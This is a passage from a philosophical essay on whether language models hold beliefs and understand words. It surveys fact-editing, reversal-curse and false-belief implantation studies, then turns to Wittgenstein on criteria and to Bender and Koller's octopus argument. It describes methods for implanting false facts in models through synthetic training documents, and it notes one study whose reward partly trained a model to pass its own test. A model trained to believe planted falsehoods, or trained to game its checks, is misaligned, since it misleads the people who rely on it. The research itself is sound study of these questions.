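The collection contains 2,000 facts recently added to the database Wikidata and 2,000 false ones, such as "The capital of France is London". Cohen and colleagues tried three methods of changing a model's adjustable numbers, on models with 1.5 billion to 20 billion of them. They counted only changes after which the model gave the new answer to the direct question, and only test questions that the model could answer beforehand. Even so, the average scores were between 38 and 66 per cent. The models nearly always gave the new answer when the question used another name for the same person, but they did much worse on the logical consequences of a change. With one model and method, they scored 53.8 per cent on these consequences for randomly chosen subjects and only 5.5 per cent for famous ones, about whom there is more to update.

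We can see one reason for this from how such methods work. One of them, ROME, treats a layer of the network as a memory. The layer multiplies a vector *k*, which stands roughly for the subject of the sentence, by a matrix of adjustable numbers *W*. The result helps to determine the answer. To change the answer, the method finds a vector *v\** that would lead to the new one, and then adds a correction Δ to the matrix so that (*W* + Δ)*k* = *v\**. The simplest correction that does this is

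```
Δ = (v* − Wk) kᵀ / ‖k‖²
```

Suppose that another question produces the vector *k′*. The correction changes its result by

```
Δk′ = (v* − Wk) × (k · k′) / ‖k‖²
```

The size of this change depends on how far *k′* points in the same direction as *k*, not on whether the answer to the other question follows from the new fact. Two questions about Prince are likely to have similar vectors, so editing the fact about his siblings may also change the model's answer about his mother. A question about Carminowe starts from a different vector, so its answer may not change at all, even though the new fact implies a new answer. ROME's actual formula is designed to limit the effect on other vectors, but not to work out what follows from the new fact.

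Later methods still have both faults. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied five of them to GPT-J, which was also used in the earlier study and has six billion adjustable numbers. On average, 62.5 per cent of the facts that should have changed as a result of an edit did so, but 64.7 per cent of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. This damage was more common where the vectors were closer together, as we would expect from the formula, though Huang and colleagues warn that this is only a correlation. They propose a method that plans the change for a whole neighbourhood of facts at once, and report improvements of at least 7 per cent on both measures.

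Cohen and colleagues also tried the much simpler method of leaving the model's numbers unchanged and beginning the question with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. This did better overall than the other methods. LLaMA, a model with seven billion adjustable numbers, scored about 29 points higher than it did with ROME, and the larger GPT-3 averaged between 78 and 90 per cent, depending on the set of facts. So at least some of these models could work out what followed from a new fact when the question stated it.

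But a person can imagine that Prince had another brother without believing it. A novelist who writes that Germany won the war can work out hundreds of consequences and believe none of them. Drawing the right conclusions is therefore good evidence that a person grasps a claim's content but poor evidence that she believes it. To tell whether she believes it, we need to know whether she relies on it when nobody has asked her to suppose it, and whether she sticks to it when challenged.

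It also isn't always clear what should follow from a change. If the capital of France is London, then London could be in France, or France could have its capital abroad. A person who came to believe this would have to give up another belief, and there is no single correct choice. Quine made the same point about science. Some failures with far-fetched facts are therefore excusable, but a model that identifies a man as Prince's brother should also identify Prince as that man's brother.

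### Facts that run one way

A model may fail to draw a simple consequence even when no one has edited its stored facts. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) further trained models on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". Thirty facts gave the description first and thirty gave the name first, each in thirty different wordings. The training text also included other facts in both orders, to help the models learn that such sentences can be reversed.

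After training on sentences that put the description before the name, the largest version of GPT-3 answered 96.7 per cent of questions correctly when given the description and asked for the name, but only 0.1 per cent when given the name and asked for the description. After training on sentences that put the name first, it scored 50 per cent on questions in the same order and zero on questions in reverse. When a model trained on name-first sentences had to supply the name, it gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one.

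Berglund and colleagues looked for the same effect in real knowledge by asking GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It could name a parent 79 per cent of the time. They then gave it the parents it had named and asked for the famous child. It succeeded with 33 per cent, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but couldn't name Tom Cruise as her son. This result is less certain than the first, because nobody outside OpenAI knew what was in GPT-4's training data. Presumably the data contained many sentences that started from Tom Cruise and few that started from his mother.

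People have a similar difficulty. Most of us recite the alphabet more slowly backwards, and psychologists have found that people recall lists less well in reverse. But Berglund and colleagues know of no case where people fail as completely as their models did.

The effect depends on how the model learns. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill gaps in a text, scored about 80 per cent on a reversal task where Llama, which learns by predicting the next word, scored zero. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that models did far better at reversal when trained on each text forwards and then backwards, with names left intact. A sceptic could reply that both methods train the model directly in what it had failed to infer.

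That reply doesn't work against the result in Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*. They added sentences to the training data that contain no new information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". A one-billion-parameter model then answered up to half of the reversed questions, compared with almost none before.

They also prove, for a very small network, why this should help. Here is a simplified version with one couple. Each row stands for the person in the question and each column for the person in the answer. On the left, the network has learned only that Alice's husband is Bob. On the right, it has also learned that Alice is Alice and Bob is Bob.

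```
         Alice  Bob               Alice  Bob
Alice      0     1       Alice      1     1
Bob        0     0       Bob        ?     1
```

Training tends to settle on the simplest matrix that fits the data, meaning the one whose singular values have the smallest sum. On the left, the simplest choice is to put zeros everywhere else, so the network doesn't link Bob to Alice. On the right, a 0 in the empty place gives a sum of √5, or about 2.24, while a 1 gives 2. The simplest matrix therefore has a 1 there, and the network can answer the question about Bob's wife although no training sentence identified her.

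So the reversal curse isn't a fundamental limit on models that predict the next word, although some researchers had concluded that it was. Half of the reversed questions still got wrong answers, however, and the network in the proof is far simpler than any model people use.

Both the model and Mrs T can produce a sentence without its most obvious consequence, but for different reasons. Berglund and colleagues found that a model could reverse a fact if the fact was in the prompt. If we remind GPT-4 that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, it can name her son. It has the concepts of a mother and a son, but can't retrieve the fact when given only the mother's name. Reminding Mrs T that McKinley was assassinated wouldn't help her, because she can already produce that sentence. The content claim is about cases like hers, in which the person no longer has the concepts.

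### Teaching the surroundings as well

If Wittgenstein is right about how we learn, then inserting a single sentence is a strange way to give anyone a belief. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared it with a method closer to the one he describes. They gave 24 false facts, one at a time, to Llama 3.3 70B, a medium-sized open model. One was that people usually bake cakes at 450 °F, when in fact they bake them at about 350 °F. For each fact they first wrote several paragraphs about a world in which it is true, with its background and its consequences. Then they tried three ways of getting the model to believe it:

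1. They told the model in its prompt, using the most convincing of twenty versions.
2. They broke the paragraphs into single claims and inserted these with AlphaEdit, one of the five methods that Huang and colleagues tested.
3. They had another model write 40,000 documents that took the fact for granted, such as news articles and textbook passages, and trained the model on them along with the same number of ordinary web pages.

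To find out how deeply the model believed the fact, they gave it tasks in which the fact mattered but didn't come up directly. For the cakes, it had to write a program for an oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. They also put it under pressure. They told it that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from common sense, or had a second model argue with it for four rounds. (They examined the model's internal states too, which is evidence of another kind.)

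The inserted claims did badly throughout. The model that had the fact in its prompt used it in its tasks but often dropped it when challenged. Only the model trained on the documents both used the fact well and held to it well when challenged. In the debates it often tried to persuade its opponent, citing details from the invented world. Slocum and colleagues also tried the method on Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and longer reasoning made almost no difference. In one case the model considered both temperatures, acknowledged that 350 °F was the common advice, and settled on 450 °F.

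This result supports the learning claim, because the method that inserted single sentences also covered the whole invented world, so its failure wasn't due to a lack of neighbouring claims. The documents also used those claims in many different connections. The two methods change the model in different ways, which alone could explain the result, but Slocum and colleagues avoided this problem in a further comparison. They kept the training the same and replaced the varied documents with rewordings of the same description. The belief then carried over less well to new tasks, and they concluded that variety was a main reason for their method's success. Wittgenstein said that we learn judgements together with their connections to others, and this model, at least, seems to have learned the belief better that way.

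The method worked worst for facts that contradict basic knowledge. One was that gravity follows an inverse cube law, so that doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the pull to an eighth instead of a quarter. The trained model used this law to solve physics problems, and even adjusted its estimate of how likely astronomers were to find distant planets. But when it had to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it correctly called the law false. Wittgenstein's remark that a belief stands fast because of what lies around it may explain this. The true law of gravity is connected to orbits, tides and centuries of astronomy, while the usual temperature for baking a cake is connected to a few recipes. This explanation is tentative, because Slocum and colleagues sorted their facts by plausibility, not by how many connections they had.

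More recent work tries to get the same depth without new training for each fact. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model on documents about thousands of false facts, with a short statement of the fact before each document. They then gave it new false facts in the same format. The model acted on these without mentioning where they came from 9 per cent of the time before the training, 65 per cent after training on 100 facts, and 86 per cent after training on 10,000.

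The researchers were right not to count answers that begin "the provided facts state", since someone who says "According to the leaflet, the museum opens at ten" has not yet told us what she thinks. But they then rewarded the model for leaving out such phrases, which partly trained it to pass their own test, and they acknowledge that this makes the results harder to trust. The model also gave up its new facts more easily under pressure than models trained on one fact each.

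Those single-fact models had become worse at telling real things from invented ones, while the model trained on many false facts kept most of this ability. Sutradhar and Roger tested this by asking the models whether various things, including Hogwarts and an invented mineral called orrenite, were real or fictional. A person who comes to believe something false about cakes doesn't usually become less sure that Hogwarts is fictional. In the models, though, changing one belief can affect others that have no logical connection with it.

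### Old names for birds

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to give old-fashioned names when asked for a kind of bird. GPT-4.1 then began to answer as if it lived in the nineteenth century, even on subjects that had nothing to do with birds. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), which repeats the experiment, notes that Betley and colleagues reported a much weaker effect in an open model and no significant effect in Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

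The training text included nothing about what year it was. The old names presumably occur mostly in old books, alongside old opinions on other subjects, so a model that learns to produce the names may adopt those opinions too. The model resembles Wittgenstein's child, who hears that someone climbed a mountain long ago and accepts, along with the story, that the mountain existed then. But unlike the child's belief, which follows from the story, a belief about the current date does not follow from an old name for a bird, and a museum curator can use such names at work while knowing what century it is.

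It is too early to conclude that GPT-4.1 came to believe it was living in the nineteenth century, because it may have been playing a part and guessing the rest of the role from a small piece of it. Either way, the things that changed together are also associated in texts. But in the reversal experiments, models learned one statement and not its logical equivalent, because the training text had put the words in only one order. If a language model has beliefs, they form a system, but the connections that training creates between them don't always match the ones that reason requires.

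### Crude tools, missing beliefs and separate fragments

Suppose a model gives a new answer to one question, but its answers about what follows from it stay the same. We might conclude that the model doesn't really believe the new answer, or we might blame the method used to change the answer. We might also say that the model believes the new answer in some settings and not in others, as people sometimes do.

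The inconsistencies that follow edits by ROME and similar methods are mostly due to the methods, so they are poor evidence about whether a model's beliefs are connected. The same kinds of model do much better when the new fact is in the prompt, and training a model on Slocum and colleagues' documents produced far more consistent results than editing the same model with AlphaEdit. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 ROME failures for each of several models, and in at least two thirds of them the model didn't return to its old answer but said "unknown" or gave some other wrong or irrelevant answer.

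A crude method of changing a model's beliefs can fail to give it the new belief. If the model names Carminowe as Prince's brother but nothing else changes, there is hardly more reason to say that it believes this than to say that Brandom's parrot believes a thing is red. The case for saying that a model believes the invented facts Berglund and colleagues trained it on is nearly as weak. The training only taught the model to respond to one kind of question, although it had the concepts needed to do more.

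What GPT-4 learned about Tom Cruise's mother is a better candidate for a belief held in a fragment, meaning one that can be used in some contexts but not others. GPT-4 could use the fact in many ways when it started from the son, but not at all when it started from the mother. People have beliefs like this too. David Lewis once admitted to having thought that a street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He relied on different parts of this on different occasions, and for a long time he didn't notice that they couldn't all be true. Lewis still had beliefs about the street, though the strong form of the content claim, on which a belief needs all its connections, implies that he didn't. It would be unfair to hold a language model to a stricter standard than Lewis.

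Lewis's beliefs became consistent once he noticed the problem, and we should expect something similar of a model with fragmented beliefs. The results of Slocum and colleagues are mildly encouraging. The model that used the false law of gravity in its calculations could reject it when it had to look for mistakes, and in general models were most likely to abandon claims under scrutiny when those claims contradicted basic knowledge. The belief about baking cakes persisted through both argument and reflection, but that isn't obviously a fault. A person who had read 40,000 documents giving the same oven temperature would probably keep her belief too.

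## What counts publicly as understanding a word

The researchers who tried to change a model's beliefs judged their success by what the model did, including the answers it gave and the oven program it wrote. Teachers judge pupils in much the same way. To find out whether a girl has understood "half", a teacher asks her to cut up an apple or share out some sweets. Wittgenstein thought that some of what the teacher sees is more than a clue to something hidden in the girl's mind, unlike the symptoms a doctor uses to detect an infection.

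### Sore throats and toothache

In the *Blue Book*, Wittgenstein notes that we answer the question "How do you know?" sometimes by giving criteria and sometimes by giving symptoms. His example is angina, meaning the throat disease and not the heart condition. Suppose medical science defines angina as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus. A doctor who says that a man has angina because she has found the bacillus in his blood has given a criterion. If she says instead that his throat is inflamed, she has given a symptom, something that experience has shown to accompany the bacillus. "Anyone with this bacillus has angina" is a loose way of stating the definition, whereas "Anyone with an inflamed throat has angina" is a hypothesis that a later case may refute.

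His other example is toothache. We learn to say that people have toothache when they do certain things, such as holding their cheeks. Suppose we then discover that a red patch appears on the cheek in these cases. The patch is a symptom, and if someone asks why it counts as a sign of toothache, we can tell him about the earlier cases. If he asks why holding the cheek counts, we have no earlier discovery to cite. We could say that people who hold their cheeks tell us they have toothache, but that only connects the gesture with some words. Wittgenstein says that at this point we have come down to conventions.

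Finding the bacillus settles whether someone has angina, because anyone with the inflammation it causes has angina by definition, but someone holding his cheek may be acting in a play rather than suffering from toothache. So a criterion for toothache, or for understanding, is publicly observable behaviour that, in suitable circumstances, is grounds for applying the word because of what the word means. Such a criterion is weaker than a definition, but nobody had to compare cases to discover that the behaviour is grounds for applying the word.

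The boundary between criteria and symptoms also moves. Doctors often use the name of a disease without deciding which signs define it, and they may later define it by what used to be a symptom. In section 354 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein says that this shifting makes it look as if there were only symptoms. We explain the word "rain" partly by how rain looks and feels, and nobody could learn the word from a barometer alone. But because feeling wet and cold can deceive us, we may want to say that we learn from experience that this feeling goes with rain, just as we learn that a falling barometer does. Yet even a deceptive feeling is a false appearance of *rain* because we explain the word partly by that feeling.

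The wording of a question may not show whether it is a request for evidence or for criteria. Hertzberg, in *Wittgenstein on Criteria and Practices*, takes "What makes you think so?" to be typically a request for evidence. But a mother who is asked what makes her think her daughter understands "half" may mention a good school report, which is a symptom, or the way the girl divides a cake, which is a criterion.

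### Why the inner needs the outer

In section 580, Wittgenstein says that an "inner process" stands in need of outward criteria. His remark concerns how words for inner processes get a use. He isn't denying that something goes on in us when we remember a name or have a toothache. Adults teach a child the word "toothache" when they see her crying and holding her jaw. If people never showed pain, no one would know when to teach her the word or when to correct her.

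In the private-language argument, Wittgenstein asks whether someone could name his own sensations without such outward signs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* defines a private language as one that only its speaker could ever understand, unlike a diary in a secret code, which somebody else could in principle decipher. In section 258 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, a man writes "S" in his calendar on each day that he has a certain sensation. The sensation has no outward signs, and he has given "S" its meaning only by concentrating on what he feels. On Thursday he writes "S" again because the sensation seems the same as Monday's, but he has nothing to compare this impression with. Whatever seems right to him will be right, Wittgenstein says, so we can't talk about "right" here. The man could consult his memory of Monday, but Wittgenstein compares this to buying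 several copies of the morning paper to check that what it said was true.

*Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments* presents as unobjectionable the first premise, that a word has meaning only if some uses of it are correct and others incorrect. The next step is harder to accept, because the man's inability to check his entry doesn't obviously imply that it is neither right nor wrong. I may be right about how many birds flew over the house yesterday, though nobody counted them. A defender can reply that we know what counting the birds would have been, whereas we have no idea what checking "S" would be. Law, in *A Short Introduction to Wittgenstein's Private Language Argument*, sets out three interpretations of the argument and thinks that none of them succeeds. Simpson (2013), in *Wittgenstein & Stage-Setting*, thinks that words have meaning only through their role in a social practice,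 and that "S" has no such role. He denies that the missing public check is the main problem.

We can accept section 580 about the word "understand" without settling this. "Understand" belongs to a common language, and parents and teachers apply it to one another and to children. People also sometimes think they understand when they don't, like the person in Wittgenstein's note to section 138 who thought he knew what "relative" and "absolute" motion meant and now sees that he doesn't. He could make this mistake only because something other than his own impression counts towards whether he understands.

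### The pupil who can go on

Sections 143 to 155 describe what else counts as understanding. A teacher writes the numerals from 0 to 9 and asks a pupil to copy them. She may guide his hand at first, but eventually he has to continue alone. If he writes them in a random order, the lesson can go no further. If he writes 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, we are tempted to say he has misunderstood. Wittgenstein thinks there is no sharp line between random and systematic mistakes. As Simpson observes, we mostly don't take a random slip to show a lack of understanding, and how much success we require depends on the subject and our purpose.

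Suppose a pupil often gets the first ten numerals right. The teacher shows him how they recur in the tens, and after some effort he continues the series correctly. Wittgenstein says that we can't state how far he must continue it before the teacher can say he has mastered the system.

Wittgenstein concludes in section 146 that the application, here the pupil's writing of numerals, "is still a criterion of understanding". We may want to object that writing numerals only applies the understanding, which is itself a state that produces the correct numerals. Wittgenstein suspects that anyone who says this is thinking of something like an algebraic formula from which the series follows. But people can apply a formula in more than one way, so we would still need to see how the pupil applied his.

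Understanding also differs from states of mind such as pain. A man may have been in pain continuously since yesterday, but it would be odd to say that he has understood the word "cube" continuously since then. Wittgenstein asks whether someone knows how to play chess all the time or only while making a move, and whether he knows the whole of chess during each move. These questions are strange because knowing how to play chess is an ability.

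Still, understanding sometimes seems to come in an instant. In section 151, A writes down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, and B exclaims, "Now I can go on!" B may have tried several formulas until he found that *n*² + *n* − 1 gives the right numbers. He may have noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or recognised the series, or perhaps he just drew a quick breath, felt that it was easy, and carried on.

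None of these events seems to be the understanding itself. B might remember the formula from his brother's exercise book and have no idea what to do with it. He could also continue the series without thinking of a formula. A feeling of ease isn't enough either, since people can have it just before they get stuck. In section 153 Wittgenstein asks why a hidden process common to all the cases, if we found one, should be the understanding. This is a good question because we would have picked out the process only by noticing that it occurred when people were able to continue the series.

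According to Wittgenstein, the circumstances entitle B to say that he can go on when the formula occurs to him. B has learned algebra and used such formulas before, so thinking of the formula gives him good reason to expect success. It would give no reason to someone who had never seen an equation. Wittgenstein suggests calling B's exclamation a signal instead of a description of his mental state, and says we judge whether he used it rightly by what he does next. Even then we have some choice. If B picks up the pencil and can't continue, we may say that he was wrong or, if a slamming door has just distracted him, that he knew a moment ago and has lost it.

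### One thousand and four

In section 185, the pupil has learned to obey orders such as "add 2", and the teacher has tested him on numbers up to 1000. She now asks him to go beyond 1000, and he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When she objects, he says that he went on in the same way. It is as if he had understood the order like this:

```
next number  =  x + 2   if x is less than 1000
                x + 4   if x is at least 1000 but less than 2000
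                x + 6   if x is at least 2000 but less than 3000
                and so on
```

Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits this rule as well as it fits ours. The same problem arises for any finite series. B's five numbers fit the formula *n*² + *n* − 1, but they also fit

```
n² + n − 1 + k(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5)
```

whatever number we choose for *k*, because one of the brackets is zero for each of the first five places. If *k* is 0, the sixth number is 41. If *k* is 1, it is 161, and with a suitable *k* it can be any number we like. Testing B on more numbers doesn't remove the difficulty, because we can always add more brackets.

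The American philosopher Saul Kripke developed this into a sceptical problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). His sceptic asks what makes it true that the teacher meant "add 2" and not the pupil's rule. All her examples fit both rules, and any explanation she had in mind could also have more than one interpretation. Wittgenstein doesn't doubt that she would have answered "1002" if asked what came after 1000, but the sceptic says that this tells us only what she would have done, not which answer her order made correct. On Kripke's reading, as Simpson describes it, following a rule has no basis except the norms a community happens to have, so we say that the pupil has misunderstood because his answers don't agree with ours.

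Section 201 partly supports this reading. Wittgenstein states the paradox that no rule can determine an action, since we can interpret any action as agreeing with the rule. But he then calls this a misunderstanding, which we fall into by giving one interpretation after another, as if each contented us until we thought of the next. He says that "there is a way of grasping a rule which is *not* an *interpretation*", and that it shows in what we call obeying the rule or going against it in actual cases. Someone who sees a signpost pointing left doesn't normally wonder whether it means she should go right. She has learned to go by signposts, in a place where people regularly use them. Simpson adds that if understanding always required interpretation, we would have to hesitate at every step, and we don't.

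This is a good answer to the regress of interpretations, but less clearly an answer to Kripke, who can reply that people's lack of hesitation is a fact about their training, and that people can be confidently wrong. Wittgenstein's modest response is that "Add 2" is an order in an established practice of arithmetic, and in that practice 1002 comes after 1000. Kripke also appeals to the community, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. But the sceptic thinks there is no fact about what the pupil has grasped, while on the other reading the teacher can state such a fact when she says that he has misunderstood.

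A finite run of correct answers doesn't prove that a pupil has grasped a rule, but the mere possibility that he is following another rule is no reason to doubt it. Teachers can stop testing because children who have learned to add 2 as far as 1000 hardly ever write 1004 next. Wittgenstein compares a pupil who writes 1004 to someone who naturally responds to pointing by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist. If many people reacted like this, short tests would be much weaker evidence of understanding.

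### The first word he read

If no particular number of correct answers marks the beginning of understanding, when does it begin? Wittgenstein considers this question for reading, by which he means saying aloud what is written, with or without understanding it. In section 157 he imagines training human beings, or other creatures, to be reading-machines. Early in his training, one pupil happens to say a word correctly. A bystander says the pupil is reading, but the teacher says it was an accident. The pupil then gets the next words right too, and after a while the teacher says he can read. Wittgenstein asks whether she was wrong about the first word.

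Wittgenstein says that it makes no sense to ask which word a pupil read first unless we define what we mean. For example, we could define it as the first word in the first series of fifty that he reads correctly. Without such a rule, "he can read" describes a change in the pupil's behaviour over many words, and we can't say at which word the change happened. By contrast, if a machine turned marks into sounds, perhaps as a player piano does, we could say that it began to read when someone had connected certain wires.

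Someone may reply that the pupil has wiring too, and that if we knew more about his brain we could see when the connection formed. In section 158 Wittgenstein asks how we know that there must be such a connection, and suggests that we may believe it only because we find this kind of account very convincing. He may be too dismissive, since scientists might find a change in the brain that came before fluent reading in every child, and we might agree to date reading from it. But we would then be adopting a new definition of "read", as doctors do when they define a disease by a bacillus, because our present use of the word doesn't fix a date.

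People can master a concept gradually. A child who correctly says "half" for the first time may have done more than guess and still not have mastered the concept. A year later she may plainly have mastered it, although nobody can say when, just as two people can be close friends without knowing when they became so. Forgetting can be equally gradual. Wittgenstein asks in what kind of case we could sensibly ask when someone stopped knowing a poem by heart. So being unable to say when someone began to understand a word is no reason to deny that he understands it now.

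### Use, explanation and response

In section 269, Wittgenstein says that a man's behaviour can show that a word means nothing to him, that he attaches the wrong meaning to it, or that he understands it correctly. He doesn't give a complete list of the criteria for understanding a word, but three kinds of behaviour are especially important in ordinary life. Each can lead us to think that someone understands a word when he doesn't, or that he doesn't when he does.

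| Criterion | Present without understanding | Absent despite understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Using the word correctly | A tourist repeats a sentence he has learned by heart | A tired man says "Tuesday" when he means "Thursday" |
| Explaining the word | A boy recites a definition of "inflation" but can't say whether prices are rising | A child uses "because" perfectly well but can't explain it |
| Responding aptly when others use it | A guest laughs at a joke because everyone else does | A soldier understands an order and refuses to obey it |

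Wittgenstein gives similar examples. In section 159, a man who wants to seem able to read Cyrillic script memorizes a Russian sentence and recites it while looking at the page. In section 236, he mentions calculating prodigies who get the right answer but can't say how. He also describes a response that only looks wrong. A speaker describes a room to someone and asks him to paint an impressionistic picture of it to show that he has understood. He paints the chairs described as green dark red, and the speaker says he has got it exactly right.

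How a person feels doesn't settle the matter either. In section 160, a fluent reader who has taken a drug reads a new text aloud, but feels as if he were reciting something he knew by heart. Yet it would be strange to say he isn't reading.

Even if we can overrule every one of these criteria, they may still be more than symptoms, because we overrule them by looking at more behaviour and at the circumstances. We expose the man with the Russian sentence by giving him another page, and the boy with the definition by asking him about the price of bread. A critic can rightly point out that scientists also correct one instrument with others, and that what they measure may still be hidden from them. But scientists can often say what the hidden thing is apart from the readings. It is much harder to say what understanding "inflation" would be apart from using the word, explaining it and following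 what others say about prices.

The criteria can also fail only so often. Wittgenstein observes that people sometimes disobey orders, but that if nobody ever obeyed one, the concept of an order would lose its purpose. He also remarks that lying has to be learned like any other language-game. A person can fake understanding Russian only where other people do understand it and listeners usually accept fluent speech as evidence of understanding.

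### What resembles a human being

All these criteria developed among human beings, and someone may object that they needn't apply to anything else. This objection is serious because a criterion gives us grounds only in suitable circumstances. Because B had learned algebra, he was justified in saying that he could go on when the formula occurred to him. Writing the series correctly up to 1000 is good evidence that a child understands it, partly because nearly all children go on from there as we do. We rarely mention such circumstances because we can usually take them for granted with people. If something other than a person writes the same numbers, we may have to find out whether those circumstances still hold.

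In section 281, Wittgenstein says that we can say only of a living human being, and of what "resembles (behaves like)" one, that it has sensations, sees or is blind, is conscious or unconscious. He asks us to look at a stone and imagine that it has sensations. We can't see how anyone could get the idea. But when we look at a wriggling fly, the difficulty disappears. The fly is very unlike us, but it moves in a way we can recognise as a sign of pain.

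In section 359 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks whether a machine could think or be in pain. He responds by asking whether the human body is such a machine, and says it surely comes as close as possible to being one. So he doesn't seem to believe that being a machine rules out thought. In section 360 he denies that "a machine surely cannot think" is an empirical statement. Nobody reached it by examining every machine and finding that none of them thinks. It reflects how we use the word "think", which we apply to human beings and what is like them. He admits that we also apply it to dolls and spirits, but earlier he calls the use of "pain" for dolls secondary. A child who pities her doll has learned about pain from people, and it is hard to imagine a community that pitied only dolls.

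In these remarks, Wittgenstein doesn't specify how close the resemblance must be, or in what respects. The words "behaves like" suggest that what a thing is made of doesn't matter. But producing the right sounds isn't enough, since he says that we don't describe a parrot or a gramophone as talking to itself. The resemblance required probably also depends on the word. Section 281 is about sensations and consciousness, whereas his discussion of reading included creatures of some other kind. A thing may have to resemble us in far more ways to be in pain than to continue a series of numbers.

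The objection therefore means that we can't assume about a machine what we assume about a child, and must either test the machine more widely or learn more about how it produces its answers. It doesn't establish that a machine which passes our tests has failed to understand. Someone who insists that only a creature exactly like us could meet the criteria has decided the question by definition.

There may also be no clear answer. In section 142, Wittgenstein says that the more abnormal a case is, the more doubtful it becomes what we should say. We fix the price of cheese by weighing it, and this would lose its point if lumps of cheese often grew or shrank for no obvious reason. Our talk of understanding similarly relies on certain abilities usually occurring together in people. A language model may often have some of these abilities without the others. If so, it would be more informative to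 say which ones it has than to say whether it understands the word.

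## Whether a system trained on text takes part in a language

People usually learn a word while doing something else. A child learns "hot" near an oven and "mine" in a quarrel over a bucket. A text-only language model learns both words from what people have written, without being in either situation. Some philosophers and linguists think this means the model does not take part in the language it produces. Others think it already does to some degree.

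### An octopus on the line

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the case against language models with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers live alone on two desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus that knows nothing about life on land taps the cable. It notices which signals tend to follow which, and after a while it can predict how one islander will reply to the other. Then it cuts the cable and starts sending the replies itself. The islander at the other end suspects nothing until a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

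Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what people use them to communicate. They conclude that a system which has only met the form of language "cannot in principle learn meaning". We can set out their argument like this:

1. To learn what expressions mean, a system must learn how they relate to what speakers use them to communicate.
2. What speakers communicate is about things outside language.
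3. Text contains only expressions.
4. So no system can learn from text alone what expressions mean.

The connection between words and the things they are about is often called grounding. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the problem of grounding to Stevan Harnad, who pointed out that a dictionary explains words only with other words. Someone who understood none of them could look up words forever without learning what any of them was about.

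The first three steps are plausible, but the fourth doesn't follow from them. Text contains only expressions, but the things people write about affect what they write. Someone with only a railway timetable can work out which stations are next to each other and which are far apart, and draw a fairly good map. But she already knows what a train is. If she didn't, she could still draw the map but wouldn't know what it represented. So a reader can learn a lot from text about how things are arranged, and the dispute is about whether that is ever enough for meaning.

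The bear makes the octopus story more persuasive than it should be. The octopus fails partly because the islanders never discussed bears, whereas a large language model has learned from a lot of text about bears and sticks and could give sensible advice. Bender and Koller can reply that more text makes no difference in principle. But then the octopus's failure isn't evidence for that principle, because an octopus that had overheard the right conversation would have given good advice without, on their view, understanding a word.

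### Patterns of use without the life

Durt, Froese and Fuchs, in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, also deny that language models understand, but they reject the sharp division between form and meaning. They ask how a model that has learned only form can produce new text that is relevant and makes sense. They answer that much of meaning lies in patterns in how people use words, and that written text preserves many of these patterns. A model reproduces them, including clichés and biases, so we can make sense of its text even if it understands nothing.

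They give an example from a survey about the Covid pandemic, which asked people whether they had had any strange or unfamiliar experiences. One answer, generated by GPT-3, a model released in 2020, describes feeling more anxious in general and having intrusive thoughts about the virus. It is easy to sympathise with. But people who wrote such things had usually been avoiding their friends and worrying about their parents, while GPT-3 had only learned how people write about these experiences.

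This explains well why the answer sounds right. But reproducing patterns doesn't by itself show that a model lacks understanding. Millière and Buckner describe a similar mistake, the redescription fallacy, in which someone infers that a model only predicts words from the fact that it was trained to predict them. People rely on patterns too. Durt and colleagues themselves compare language to a glove that our hands have shaped and that now affects how we can move them. So the difference between GPT-3 and people must be the experiences and activities that GPT-3 lacks. These matter a great deal to a report of anxiety, which is false if nobody was anxious, but they hardly matter to the statement that seven is prime.

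In a later paper, *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, Durt distinguishes the text around a word, which he calls co-text, from the wider context in which people use it. He discusses an example from the computational linguist Christopher Manning, in which someone who has never come across a shehnai learns something about the word's meaning from hearing that it is like a traditional Indian oboe. Manning thinks that models also learn meanings from connections like this. Durt replies that the explanation helps only people who already understand some of its words, and that ultimately we have to consider the entire language in which the words have meaning.

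The first half of this reply seems right. It resembles Wittgenstein's claim that pointing at two nuts teaches the word "two" only to a learner with suitable abilities. But to learn about the shehnai, she needs to know something about music or oboes, but not about mortgages. Durt also observes that babies understand other people's behaviour and shared situations before they know any words. So a language learner needs some start outside text, but that start can be small and can't require knowing an entire language.

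### Answering for what one says

*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) applies Brandom's account of assertion to language models. On this account, if I tell you that the shop is open, I commit myself to that claim and to what follows from it, such as that you can buy milk there. If I have just walked past and seen people going in, I am also entitled to the claim. You can ask how I know, and if the shop turns out to be shut, you can blame me for your wasted journey. People keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements, which Brandom calls scorekeeping.

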